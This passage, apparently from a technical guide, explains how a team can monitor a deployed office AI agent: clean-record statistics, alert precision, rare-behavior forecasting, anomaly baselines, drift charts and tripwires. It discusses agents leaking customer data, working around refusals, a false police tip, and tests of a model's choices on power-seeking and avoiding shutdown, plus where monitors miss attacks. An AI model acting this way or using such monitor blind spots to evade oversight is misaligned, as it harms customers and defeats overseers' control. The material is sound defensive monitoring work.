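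Repeated tasks also inflate the run count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. If the office agent's 60,000 runs consist of 300 tasks repeated 200 times each, the record provides little evidence about how the agent would handle a 301st. If we treat the 300 as a random sample of what employees might request, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of tasks that lead to harm.

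Small changes in a request can have large effects. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. Chat models answering harmful questions are very different from an office agent summarizing complaints, but the result shows that a clean record on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee much about a slightly different set.

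Strictly, a new model version resets the count of clean runs to zero. After one day and 2,000 clean runs, the bound is 3/2,000, or three harmful runs a day. The team might reasonably believe that the new version resembles the old one and count each old run as a tenth of a run. The prior is then about Beta(1, 6,000), and the bound after the first day is 3/8,000, or about one harmful run every 1.3 days. The team has to choose the one-tenth weight by judging how similar the two versions are, because no statistical rule supplies it.

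A clean record can include harm that nobody noticed. If the company would notice only a fraction s of leaks, a clean record bounds the rate of noticed leaks at 3/n and the rate of all leaks at 3/(s × n). With s at 10%, the office agent could be leaking data once a day. Slow discovery has the same effect. The false homicide tip described above went undetected for 72 days, so the agent behind it would have had a clean record at the end of its first month.

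Unnoticed harm is probably the most serious of these problems for the office team, because a contractor who receives 140 customers' details has little reason to report it. It is also the easiest to reduce. If the team carefully checks 3,000 randomly chosen old runs and finds no leak, it can put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the leak rate without relying on anyone to complain.

### A warning sign that no harm has followed

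The rule of three also applies to a single indicator. In the earlier example, a person or system refused the agent something in 600 of its 60,000 runs. No harm followed, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm after a refusal is 3/600, or 0.5%, compared with 0.005% for an average run. Refusals could therefore make harm a hundred times more likely, or have nothing to do with it, and the record could easily be just as clean.

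The bound is looser for rarer signs. In 90 of the 600 runs, the agent tried another route after the refusal. This is a more worrying sign, but 90 harmless cases are still consistent with a chance of harm as high as 3.3%. Waiting would help little, because at 20 refusals a day, the team would need more than eight years of clean records to bring the bound for refusals down to today's bound for an average run.

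A clean record can therefore measure how often a sign occurs but can't show that it predicts harm, which takes staged misbehavior.

### Why most alerts are false

Precision, the share of alerts that concern real harm, depends on three numbers. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, Bayes' formula gives

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all runs that are harmful and raise an alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and raise an alert. When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1 and most alerts are false.

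*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this formula to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. People who judge such problems by intuition tend to ignore the base rate. For example, if one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

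Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. At ten records per event, that makes 100,000 events, two of which are break-ins. A detector that caught both break-ins but raised false alarms on one event in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. To make two-thirds of its alarms real, it would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Several of the systems whose test results Axelsson reviewed had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than that, although the best came close.

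The office agent's numbers are similar. If its harm rate is 1 in 20,000, the highest the clean record allows, and a monitor detects 95% of harmful runs, the monitor raises a true alert about once every ten and a half days.

| False positive rate | False alerts | Alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 a day | About 2,100 |
| 1% | 20 a day | About 210 |
| 0.1% | 2 a day | About 22 |
| 0.005% | 1 every ten days | About 2 |

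Improving detection barely changes the number of alerts reviewers read for each true one (last column). If a monitor with a 1% false positive rate caught every harmful run instead of 95% of them, that number would still be about 200. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would reduce it nearly tenfold.

The table is also optimistic about the monitor, because it uses the *upper bound* on the harm rate. That bound is cautious for estimating harm, but it makes each alert look more likely to be true. With the Bayesian average of 1 in 60,000, the 10% monitor raises about 6,300 alerts for each true one. Winkler and colleagues describe a case where a cautious bound had the opposite effect, making a positive result look less likely to be true. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three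 bound as the test's false positive rate, Bayes' formula put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. With their average estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. They recommend using the average in such calculations instead of the bound.

Published tests of agent monitors rarely show this effect because their test sets contain so much misbehavior. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. They then trained a detector that ranked a random hijacked run above a random harmless one 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At the office agent's rate of 1 in 20,000, it would raise about 5,000 false alerts for each true one.

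Precision also depends on how many harmless runs look like attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only that share, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. With the same monitor, an office that sends many legitimate mailings of customer data would see a larger share of false alerts than one that sends few.

A test set in which most runs failed can overstate how precise a detector will be when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a detector of failed agent runs with 97% to 99% precision on a set in which 87% of runs had failed. At a 10% false positive rate, its precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. Computer security teams have had this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by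 Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), reports that one large operation could link only about 0.01% of its daily alerts to true attacks.

### The ceiling set by 20 reviews a day

If the team can review only 20 of its 2,000 daily runs, and nearly all runs are harmless, the false positive rate can't exceed about 1%, whatever the detection rate. This limit applies to all the team's indicators combined, so if ten indicators raise false alerts on different runs, their rates can average only 0.1% each.

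When a monitor raises more alerts than reviewers can read, they miss some of the true ones. A monitor with 95% detection and a 10% false positive rate raises 200 alerts a day. If reviewers pick 20 at random, they will see only about a tenth of the true alerts, which lowers the effective detection rate to 9.5%. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate is 1% would be better even if detection fell to 50%, because reviewers could then read every alert. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also advises choosing the threshold by the number of alerts that people can handle.

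Some monitors can't meet a strict limit on false alerts at any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that many give only a few distinct scores. If a monitor grades runs from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of harmless runs a 10, alerting only on 10s still raises 60 false alerts a day in the office. The team can learn this from its clean record before staging any tests.

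A stricter goal is for half of all alerts to be true, which would require a false positive rate of about 0.005%. The clean record is barely long enough to check this. If an indicator never fired in 60,000 harmless runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60,000, or 0.005%, for its false positive rate. An indicator that fired even once might be too noisy for this goal.

But the office may not need half of its alerts to be real. At a 1% false positive rate, reviewers read about 210 alerts to find one leak. If each takes ten minutes, that is 35 hours of work, which might be worth it to protect 140 customers. The greater worry is that reviewers will pay less attention after so many false alerts.

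The team can also monitor fewer runs. Suppose that only 200 runs a day send email outside the company. If the team monitors only these for leaks by email, the base rate among monitored runs is ten times higher, and the monitor can have a false positive rate of 10% without exceeding 20 alerts a day. However, it will miss any harm done another way.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

The rule of three uses only whether each run did harm. A method from researchers at Anthropic, described in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), also uses how close each case came to causing harm. A model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so a request that produced a harmless answer once may have a 1% chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability.

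The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of requests, say 1,000, like those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability p, for example by sampling many answers.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer requests, such as the riskiest in 100,000.

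Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of cases above a score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Extending the line gives about 4.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each might well have been clean.

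Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is a rough stand-in for the probability of a useful harmful answer.

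A second set of tests is closer to agent misbehavior. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model's role, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is the case that matters to a team with a clean record. The model was also only choosing answers from a list, which is quite different from acting through tools.

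The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the sample, and the requests in both came from the same source. When a rare kind of request is missing from the sample, the forecast can be too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example using real user prompts marked as toxic. It forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The ten highest scores describe only the kinds of request in the sample, so a line through them can't predict the scores of a different kind.

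Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model must protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks rarer. They tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A company that rents its model from a developer also usually can't retrain it this way.

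Other researchers have reduced the sampling needed to estimate these probabilities. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning, but it requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead allocates more samples to partly written answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates for one rare behavior, extreme use of computing resources, varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts, so an estimate for one agent is a poor guide to another.

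The office team could try the original method by replaying 1,000 past tasks 100 times each in a safe copy of the office. The 100,000 runs would be more than the agent completed in its first month. If fewer than ten tasks produced a leak, the team would have too few points for the line, because tasks with no leaks would have an estimated probability of zero, which has no usable score. The team could instead forecast a more common event that comes before a leak, such as the agent writing account numbers to a working file.

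Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, as a measure of how close it is to an unwanted behavior. For the office agent, that would mean replaying a sample of each week's new tasks. A rise in the highest probability would be a leading indicator that doesn't require a past incident, although tasks unlike any in the sample could cause a leak without warning.

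## Baselines of normal behavior for anomaly detection

The office team can use its 60,000 runs without a known incident for anomaly detection. The team records certain facts about each run, builds a baseline from them, scores each new run by how far it departs from the baseline, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. This doesn't require any examples of past failures. The main weakness is that a harmful run can look ordinary and so get a low score.

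### What to record

The agent's logs can include which tools it called and in what order, the arguments it gave them, which data they accessed and how much, how often the agent retried, and how often a system denied its requests. Recording only tool names and data sizes keeps customer data out of the monitor but loses most of the signal.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on sessions in which attackers had altered the inputs or outputs of an agent's tools. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of each call's arguments ranked an attacked session above a harmless one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector given the text of the arguments and responses did so 92% of the time. Zavrak trained both detectors on labeled attacks, which the office team doesn't have, so the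 experiment is stronger evidence about which data reveal attacks than about how well a baseline of harmless runs would detect them.

The right measurements also depend on the agent's job. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests outgoing email volume and retrievals across customers for a support agent, and commit rates and executed commands for a coding agent. The office team can start from the ten candidates it already has.

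### A table of transitions

One of the simplest baselines is a table of how often a call to one tool directly follows a call to another, for every pair of tools. Suppose the team counts about 170,000 transitions in 40,000 of its old runs, including the start and end of each run. The percentages below are invented.

| Previous step | Search | Code | Write | Email | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 5% | 15% | 10% | – |
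| Search | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Code | 10% | 25% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Write | 5% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Email | 4% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 80% |

A transition with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. A transition that happens half the time scores 1 bit, and one that happens one time in a thousand scores about 10. A run's score is the average surprise of its transitions.

The leak in the running example goes from search to code to write to email. Its transitions have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 50%, 40% and 80%, with surprises of 0.5, 2.3, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.3 bits. Their average surprise is 1.1 bits, below the average of about 1.7 bits for all transitions in normal work.

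Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a test email, run a script to check that it arrived, and send a confirmation. The transitions have probabilities of 10%, 1%, 5% and 80%, which gives an average surprisal of 3.7 bits, so this harmless run is scored as far more anomalous than the leak.

The table does so badly because it contains only tool names. The team can improve it by treating calls with different contents as different events. For example, the team can count files with more than ten account numbers separately from ordinary files, and emails that send an attachment to an outside address separately from other emails. If 1% of the calls after a script write such a file, step 3 of the leak scores 6.6 bits. If the agent wrote 1,000 such files in the old runs and emailed two of them outside, step 4 scores 9.0 bits.

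Distinguishing more types of call leaves fewer observations of each transition. With ten types, the table has about 100 cells and an average of 1,700 transitions in each, but with 100 types it has about 10,000 cells and an average of 17. Some harmless transitions will not appear in the data, so their estimated probability would be zero and their surprise infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small number, such as one, to every count.

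The team also has to decide how to combine the surprise of each step into a score for the run. An average can hide one alarming step among twenty ordinary ones, so the highest surprise in the run may be a better score. That score can also trigger an alert at step 3, before the email. But the test email would trigger the same alert, because the step from email to code also has a probability of 1%. More elaborate detectors learn longer sequences from software logs, and Huang and colleagues compared several of them on agent runs.

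### A threshold from harmless runs alone

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the alert threshold without any examples of harm. The team built its table from 40,000 runs and held back the other 20,000. It scores those, and then gives each new run a p-value:

p = (1 + number of held-back runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n, the number of held-back runs, is 20,000. If 99 of them score at least as high as the new run, p is 100/20,001, or about 0.5%. If the team raises an alert whenever p is 0.5% or less, harmless runs will set off at most ten alerts a day on average, half of what the reviewers can examine.

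The guarantee requires new harmless runs to come from the same source as the held-back runs, and the held-back runs to be separate from those in the table. A table fits its own runs better than new ones, so reusing them would make the scores, and therefore the threshold, too low. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the score is. Even a score based on the length of the customer's name would satisfy it, so a calibrated monitor may still detect nothing.

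A small calibration set limits how strict the alert threshold can be, because no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-back runs. With 50 runs, the minimum is about 2%, so an alert threshold of 0.5% would never be reached. The team needs at least 199 runs to use that threshold.

Even 199 runs may not be enough in practice. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, while a company has only one. With 199 runs and a 0.5% rule, about one team in seven would draw a calibration set that gave a true false positive rate above 1%. With 20,000 runs, the true rate would almost certainly lie between 0.35% and 0.65%. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter thresholds that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, though these miss more anomalies.

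As with the rule of three, repeated tasks make the set effectively smaller than its run count.

### Starting without a history

On launch day the team has no runs to build a baseline from, but it can get a provisional one from four sources. Each describes something slightly different from the agent in normal use.

Test runs before launch are the easiest to collect. The testers know what each run was supposed to do, so they can discard the bad ones. But their requests are tidy and don't cover everything employees will ask for. A baseline can learn the peculiarities of its tasks instead of the difference between normal and abnormal behavior. Zavrak's detector limited to names, lengths and fingerprints scored 90% when the test sessions used the same tasks as the training sessions, but 64% on new tasks. When the detector was also given content, its score dropped from 99% to 89%.

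Another agent's record offers more data, but thresholds set from it rarely carry over, as *CURA*'s tests also showed. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors only on healthy runs and tested them on 2,823 runs by several agents. When a monitor fitted to one model was used on another with the same tasks and tools, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones only 53% of the time and raised alerts on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey refitted the monitor to the new model's own healthy runs, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones 89% of the time.

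In another of Dubey's tests, on trajectories from an outside benchmark, the monitor's ranking was decent at 75%. But with a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alerts would have caught.

A written specification needs no data, so it works from the first run. The team lists what the agent may do, and anything else counts as abnormal. For example, the agent may search customer records, write only to its working folder, and email addresses in the request or the address book. Each alert can be explained by the rule the agent broke. The list will be incomplete, though, as Anthropic's list of forbidden actions was before the false police tip. A specification can also allow every step of a harmful run, as the example above does with the leak. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) say in *TraceAegis* that they learn rules from past runs because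 complete rules are hard to write.

A limited first release gives the most realistic data. The company might let 50 employees use the agent for two weeks, with the mail system holding every outgoing message until a person approves it. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks of data for each agent's baseline. At 20 reviews a day, the team could check 280 runs in two weeks. If all were harmless, the rule of three would put the share of harmful runs at no more than about 1.1%. But early users tend to be enthusiasts with their own habits, and two weeks may not include a month-end or tax season. Ordinary work at the first month-end after full release would then look like widespread misbehavior.

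The four can be used in sequence. The specification and the test runs provide a baseline for the limited release. The runs from that release then replace the test runs and are used to set the first proper threshold, while the specification continues to apply.

### Misbehavior already in the baseline

Any baseline from real use may contain harm that nobody noticed. The highest rate consistent with the clean record is 1 harmful run in 20,000, which would mean about three leaks in the office team's 60,000 runs. Three leaks would barely change a threshold that flags one run in 200.

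An anomaly threshold works less well when misbehavior is frequent. Suppose the agent has attached its working files to outside emails in 2% of runs since launch. A threshold at the top 0.5% of scores would flag only a quarter of those runs, even if they all scored higher than every harmless run. If they were common enough to count as normal in the table, they might not score high at all.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured how much detection suffers when the baseline contains outliers. They used nine standard datasets, none of them about agents. On the six image datasets, they set a target false positive rate of 1% with a baseline that was 3% outliers. The actual false positive rate fell to about 0.5%, and they would have caught about 55% more outliers using a clean baseline.

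Deleting the highest-scoring runs without reviewing them is a poor remedy because some are harmless. In the same tests, it raised the false positive rate to 2.7%. When Bashari and colleagues instead had people label the 50 highest-scoring cases and removed only the true outliers, the false positive rate stayed at its 1% target, and detection came within a few percent of what a clean baseline would give.

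Labeling 50 runs would take the office reviewers two and a half days, so it is one of the best uses of their time before launch or soon after. It only works for misbehavior that scores high, so reviewers also need to read some runs at random to find leaks that look routine in the table.

### Slow drift and the cumulative-sum chart

An alert on a single run can't show gradual change in an agent's behavior. Suppose the agent writes an average of 40 files containing account numbers a day, with a standard deviation of 8. The average then rises to 48, perhaps because a new employee gives it broader requests. A rule that triggers at 64 files, three standard deviations above the original average, would take an average of 44 days to trigger.

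A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become convincing. Each day's figure is first converted to z, the number of standard deviations above the normal average. The chart then computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

S starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and S never goes below zero, so a quiet month can't offset a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5, the defaults in SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a template for quality engineers.

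| Day | Files | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 52 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| 4 | 47 | 0.875 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 49 | 1.125 | 2.625 |

No single day here is unusual, but S is already halfway to the limit. The chart takes about ten days, on average, to detect a rise of one standard deviation.

The average run length is the expected number of measurements, such as daily figures, before an alarm. The team wants it to be long while nothing has changed and short after a change. The software company SAS describes choosing h and k to get the desired average run length in each case. If the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve, k = 0.5 and h = 5 give about 930 days between false alarms. Lowering h to 4 cuts the delay in detecting a change from about ten days to eight, but false alarms then occur about every 340 days.

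These times depend on how often the chart is updated. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies such charts to individual words in a model's output, equates an average run length of 100 steps with a 1% false alarm rate per step. If the office team updated its chart after every run instead of every day, 930 runs between false alarms would mean two false alarms a day. Ten charts updated daily would together raise a false alarm about every three months.

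The figure of 930 days between false alarms also depends on knowing the normal average exactly. An average estimated from 30 days of data is typically off by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that much, false alarms come about every 220 days instead. Weekly patterns cause more trouble, so the team should compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks.

The evidence that these charts work on language models is thin. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on one model's dialogues and applied it unchanged to two others. As with Dubey's monitors, the settings did not transfer, and the rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simple threshold rule detected 11 and 16 of the 18, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift.

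Dubey used CUSUM within single runs, adding up the surprise of successive steps. This worked much better than scoring each step separately when a run continued for at least nine steps after something went wrong, but only slightly better when it ended within three. The office agent's leak takes four steps, so CUSUM is more useful for daily figures than for catching that leak. None of Dubey's monitors that relied on step-by-step surprise caught slow changes of goal within a run.

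### When the agent changes

A new model version can make the whole baseline obsolete. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompts, the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal rules as other sources of drift. The team should log the version of the model and of each of these with every run, so that when alerts rise it can check whether something changed that day.

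Before switching to a new version, the team can test whether the old baseline still fits:

1. Replay 1,000 stored tasks in a safe copy of the office, once with the old version and once with the new one.
2. Count the runs with p-values of 0.5% or less. If the baseline fits, there should be about five for each version.
3. If the new version has 50 and the old one has five, read the 50 before accepting them as normal. They may contain a new way of working or a new way of leaking data.
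4. Send a tenth of the real work, about 200 runs a day, to the new version, and collect at least a week of runs for a new threshold.

The replay includes the old version because the safe copy may differ from the real office. If both versions have 50 low p-values, the copy is probably the cause. During the week of partial release, the team has no reliable anomaly threshold for the new version, so it must rely more on the written specification and on holding outgoing email.

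Skipping step 3 would be the most serious mistake. Recalibration defines normal as whatever the agent currently does. If an update makes the agent twice as likely to work around a refusal, recalibration will adjust the threshold, and alerts will return to ten a day.

Regular updates to the baseline can also hide a problem that grows slowly. AWS recommends rolling baselines, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents, because every day will eventually look abnormal against a baseline frozen at launch. But if the number of files with account numbers grows by 2% a week, no week will look unusual compared with the one before, and after a year the number will have nearly tripled. The team can use the rolling baseline for daily alerts and keep the original figures for a quarterly comparison.

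### Tests on agent trajectories

Two published systems use more elaborate baselines. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) first tried a simple method, which converted the text of each step into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), averaged the embeddings over the whole run, and looked for outliers. Three standard outlier detectors had F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.69. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and detection rate are both high. Averaging hides a bad step among good ones, as it does with surprise in the transition table.

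Advani then trained a model to match tasks with their trajectories, so that a run unsuited to its task would stand out. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the model still ignored the order of the steps. The final system processes the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers, reconstructs the run from those numbers, and compares the numbers with the task. A run is suspect if the reconstruction is poor or the run doesn't fit its task. The system's F1 was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other.

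The model learned from 5,752 good runs, but the test was easier than real monitoring. The anomalies were good runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps, such as searching for new apps during a telephone-contract task. Advani also chose the threshold using anomalies made the same way. The system caught 86% and 92% of the runs in two outside collections of attacks and failures, but neither contained harmless runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more.

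The precision and detection figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 4% to 10%. In the office, that would be about 80 to 190 false alerts a day.

Liu and colleagues' TraceAegis builds its profile using only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can collect these without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, which suits a company that rents its model. The system first infers from past runs which tools must come before others and which can run in either order. It then splits the runs into short standard sequences and has a language model summarize the conditions for each. In a clinic, for example, a referral to orthopedics follows a complaint about a knee or an arm. A new run fails if it breaks the expected order, or if it follows a familiar order but breaks the conditions.

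Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, and half followed a familiar one with the wrong content. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, it detected 96% of the clinic agent's abnormal runs with 97% precision, and 93% of the purchasing agent's with 93% precision. The same model without the learned profile detected 78% and 76%. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, precision for the clinic agent fell to 72%.

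The clinic figures imply a false positive rate of about 3% at best, or some 60 false alerts a day at the office agent's volume. Both test agents also followed fixed workflows, which makes normal order easy to learn. In a trial at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had tampered with, but Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for that trial. The agent in that trial also had a fixed workflow, with five stages. Detection would be harder for an office agent that takes free-form requests.

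Commercial products add a second stage to deal with false alerts. In September 2026, Google offered Agent Anomaly Detection as a private preview. *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two layers: a statistical check of all traffic that takes little compute, and a language model that examines the flagged sessions. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* adds a third layer that analyzes individual tool calls. The system works from logs, outside the agent's workflow, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it may not report an email leak until after the agent has sent the email.

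Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false positive rates, so the product is an example of current practice but not evidence that the design works. The second layer may be a weak point, since *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggle to tell abnormal trajectories from normal ones.

### The gap between unusual and harmful

The main objection to anomaly detection comes from Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on detecting break-ins to computer networks. Researchers had published many anomaly detectors for this purpose, but companies rarely used them. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to past examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. They also described a "semantic gap" between reporting that something is abnormal and knowing whether it is an attack. Network traffic varies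 so much that harmless oddities appear constantly, and each one takes up an analyst's time.

The objection applies to agents, since an unusual action isn't necessarily harmful. Pogorelec repeats Google's example of an inventory agent that pages through an entire catalog because a user asked to see 100 items at a time. This is unusual but breaks no explicit rule, and someone still has to decide whether it matters. Harmful behavior can also look normal. When attackers in Zavrak's study changed only the arguments of a call, such as a file path, the detector caught 37% of the 57 attacked sessions. Dubey's main monitor caught about half of the cases in which an agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

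A broad anomaly monitor is worth keeping because a team without incidents has few other ways to find harms it hasn't imagined. AISI caught its July incident this way. But that doesn't justify giving the monitor all 20 daily reviews.

A stronger reply is that an agent, unlike network traffic, comes with a written request stating what it is supposed to do. The monitor can check whether a run is unusual *for this request*, which is much closer to checking whether something is wrong. Advani's results support this, since matching runs to their tasks improved detection even before the system considered order. The team can further narrow the gap between unusual and wrong by measuring only departures that could lead to a harm on its list. For example, an unusual number of account numbers in a file bound for a design contractor needs little interpretation. Sommer and Paxson themselves recommended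 a narrow scope and a clear idea of the threat.

Even so, narrowing the scope makes surprises harder to catch. The request also doesn't settle every case. In the running example, the employee did ask for an email to the contractor, and only the attachment's contents were wrong.

When a team can specify a failure exactly, a direct check may work better than any baseline. Dubey compared an anomaly monitor with simple checks that recalculated an agent's stated total from the results its tools had returned. The checks caught 60% of failures with no false alerts, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alerts on 11 of 63 healthy runs.

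## Tripwires for events that should never happen

A tripwire flags a single event that should never happen. Like checking an agent's stated total, it requires no examples of failure. It relies instead on a claim about the office's ordinary work, which the team knows well, such as "no task requires this password". The team can check the claim on launch day by asking the employees who assign the tasks, and after a month by searching the 60,000 old runs for a counterexample.

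Tripwires are attractive because harm is rare. If an event never occurred in the old runs, half of the alerts on it could plausibly be real, a far higher share than the anomaly detectors described above achieved.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "tripwire" in *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a mechanism that tests an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down at signs of dangerous activity. The office team needs a narrower tripwire that checks individual tool calls.

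### Decoys, forbidden events and hard limits

A decoy is an object that looks useful but has no legitimate use, such as a fake credential, file, customer record or tool. Because the company made the decoy, it knows that nobody needs it.

A forbidden event is a real action that the operator's rules exclude, such as an email to a recipient outside the allowed list or a change to the agent's own permissions. This kind of tripwire gives false alarms when the rules don't cover all legitimate work. For example, an email to a new supplier who is missing from the list will set it off.

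A hard limit is a threshold that legitimate work should never exceed, such as a cap on records read in one run, money spent in a day, or retries after a refusal. The team can set each limit from its incident-free history, which shows how large ordinary jobs get.

### Honeytokens and honeywords

Computer security has long used decoys such as honeypots, which are computers that exist only to attract intruders. In February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros proposed on a mailing list that companies could use accounts and documents the same way, and called them "honeytokens". Spitzner (2003) replied the same day with the example of a document titled "payroll" that contains a unique tracking number, which network sensors can use to recognize the document whenever it moves.

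A Symantec article (2003) describes a hospital where hundreds of employees are allowed to read patient records. Tracking who is allowed to see which record is complicated and produces many false alarms. Instead, the hospital adds a record for an invented patient named John F. Kennedy. Nobody is treating this patient, so anyone who opens the record is probably snooping. The article adds that the person may only be confused, so the hospital needs other evidence to establish intent.

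*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applied the idea to stolen password files. Such files normally contain hashes, scrambled versions of passwords that are hard to reverse. The paper proposed storing several false passwords, or honeywords, with the real one for each account. A thief who reverses the hashes can't tell which password is real. A separate server, the honeychecker, records which one is real and raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with a honeyword. With 19 honeywords per account, a thief who chose at random would set off the alarm 95% of the time.

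### Professional attackers against decoys

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an experiment with 123 professional security testers. Each spent a day attacking an identical simulated network of 50 real machines. For 60 of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys, which responded to scans like real machines but were impossible to break into. The experimenters told about half of the testers that the network might contain deception.

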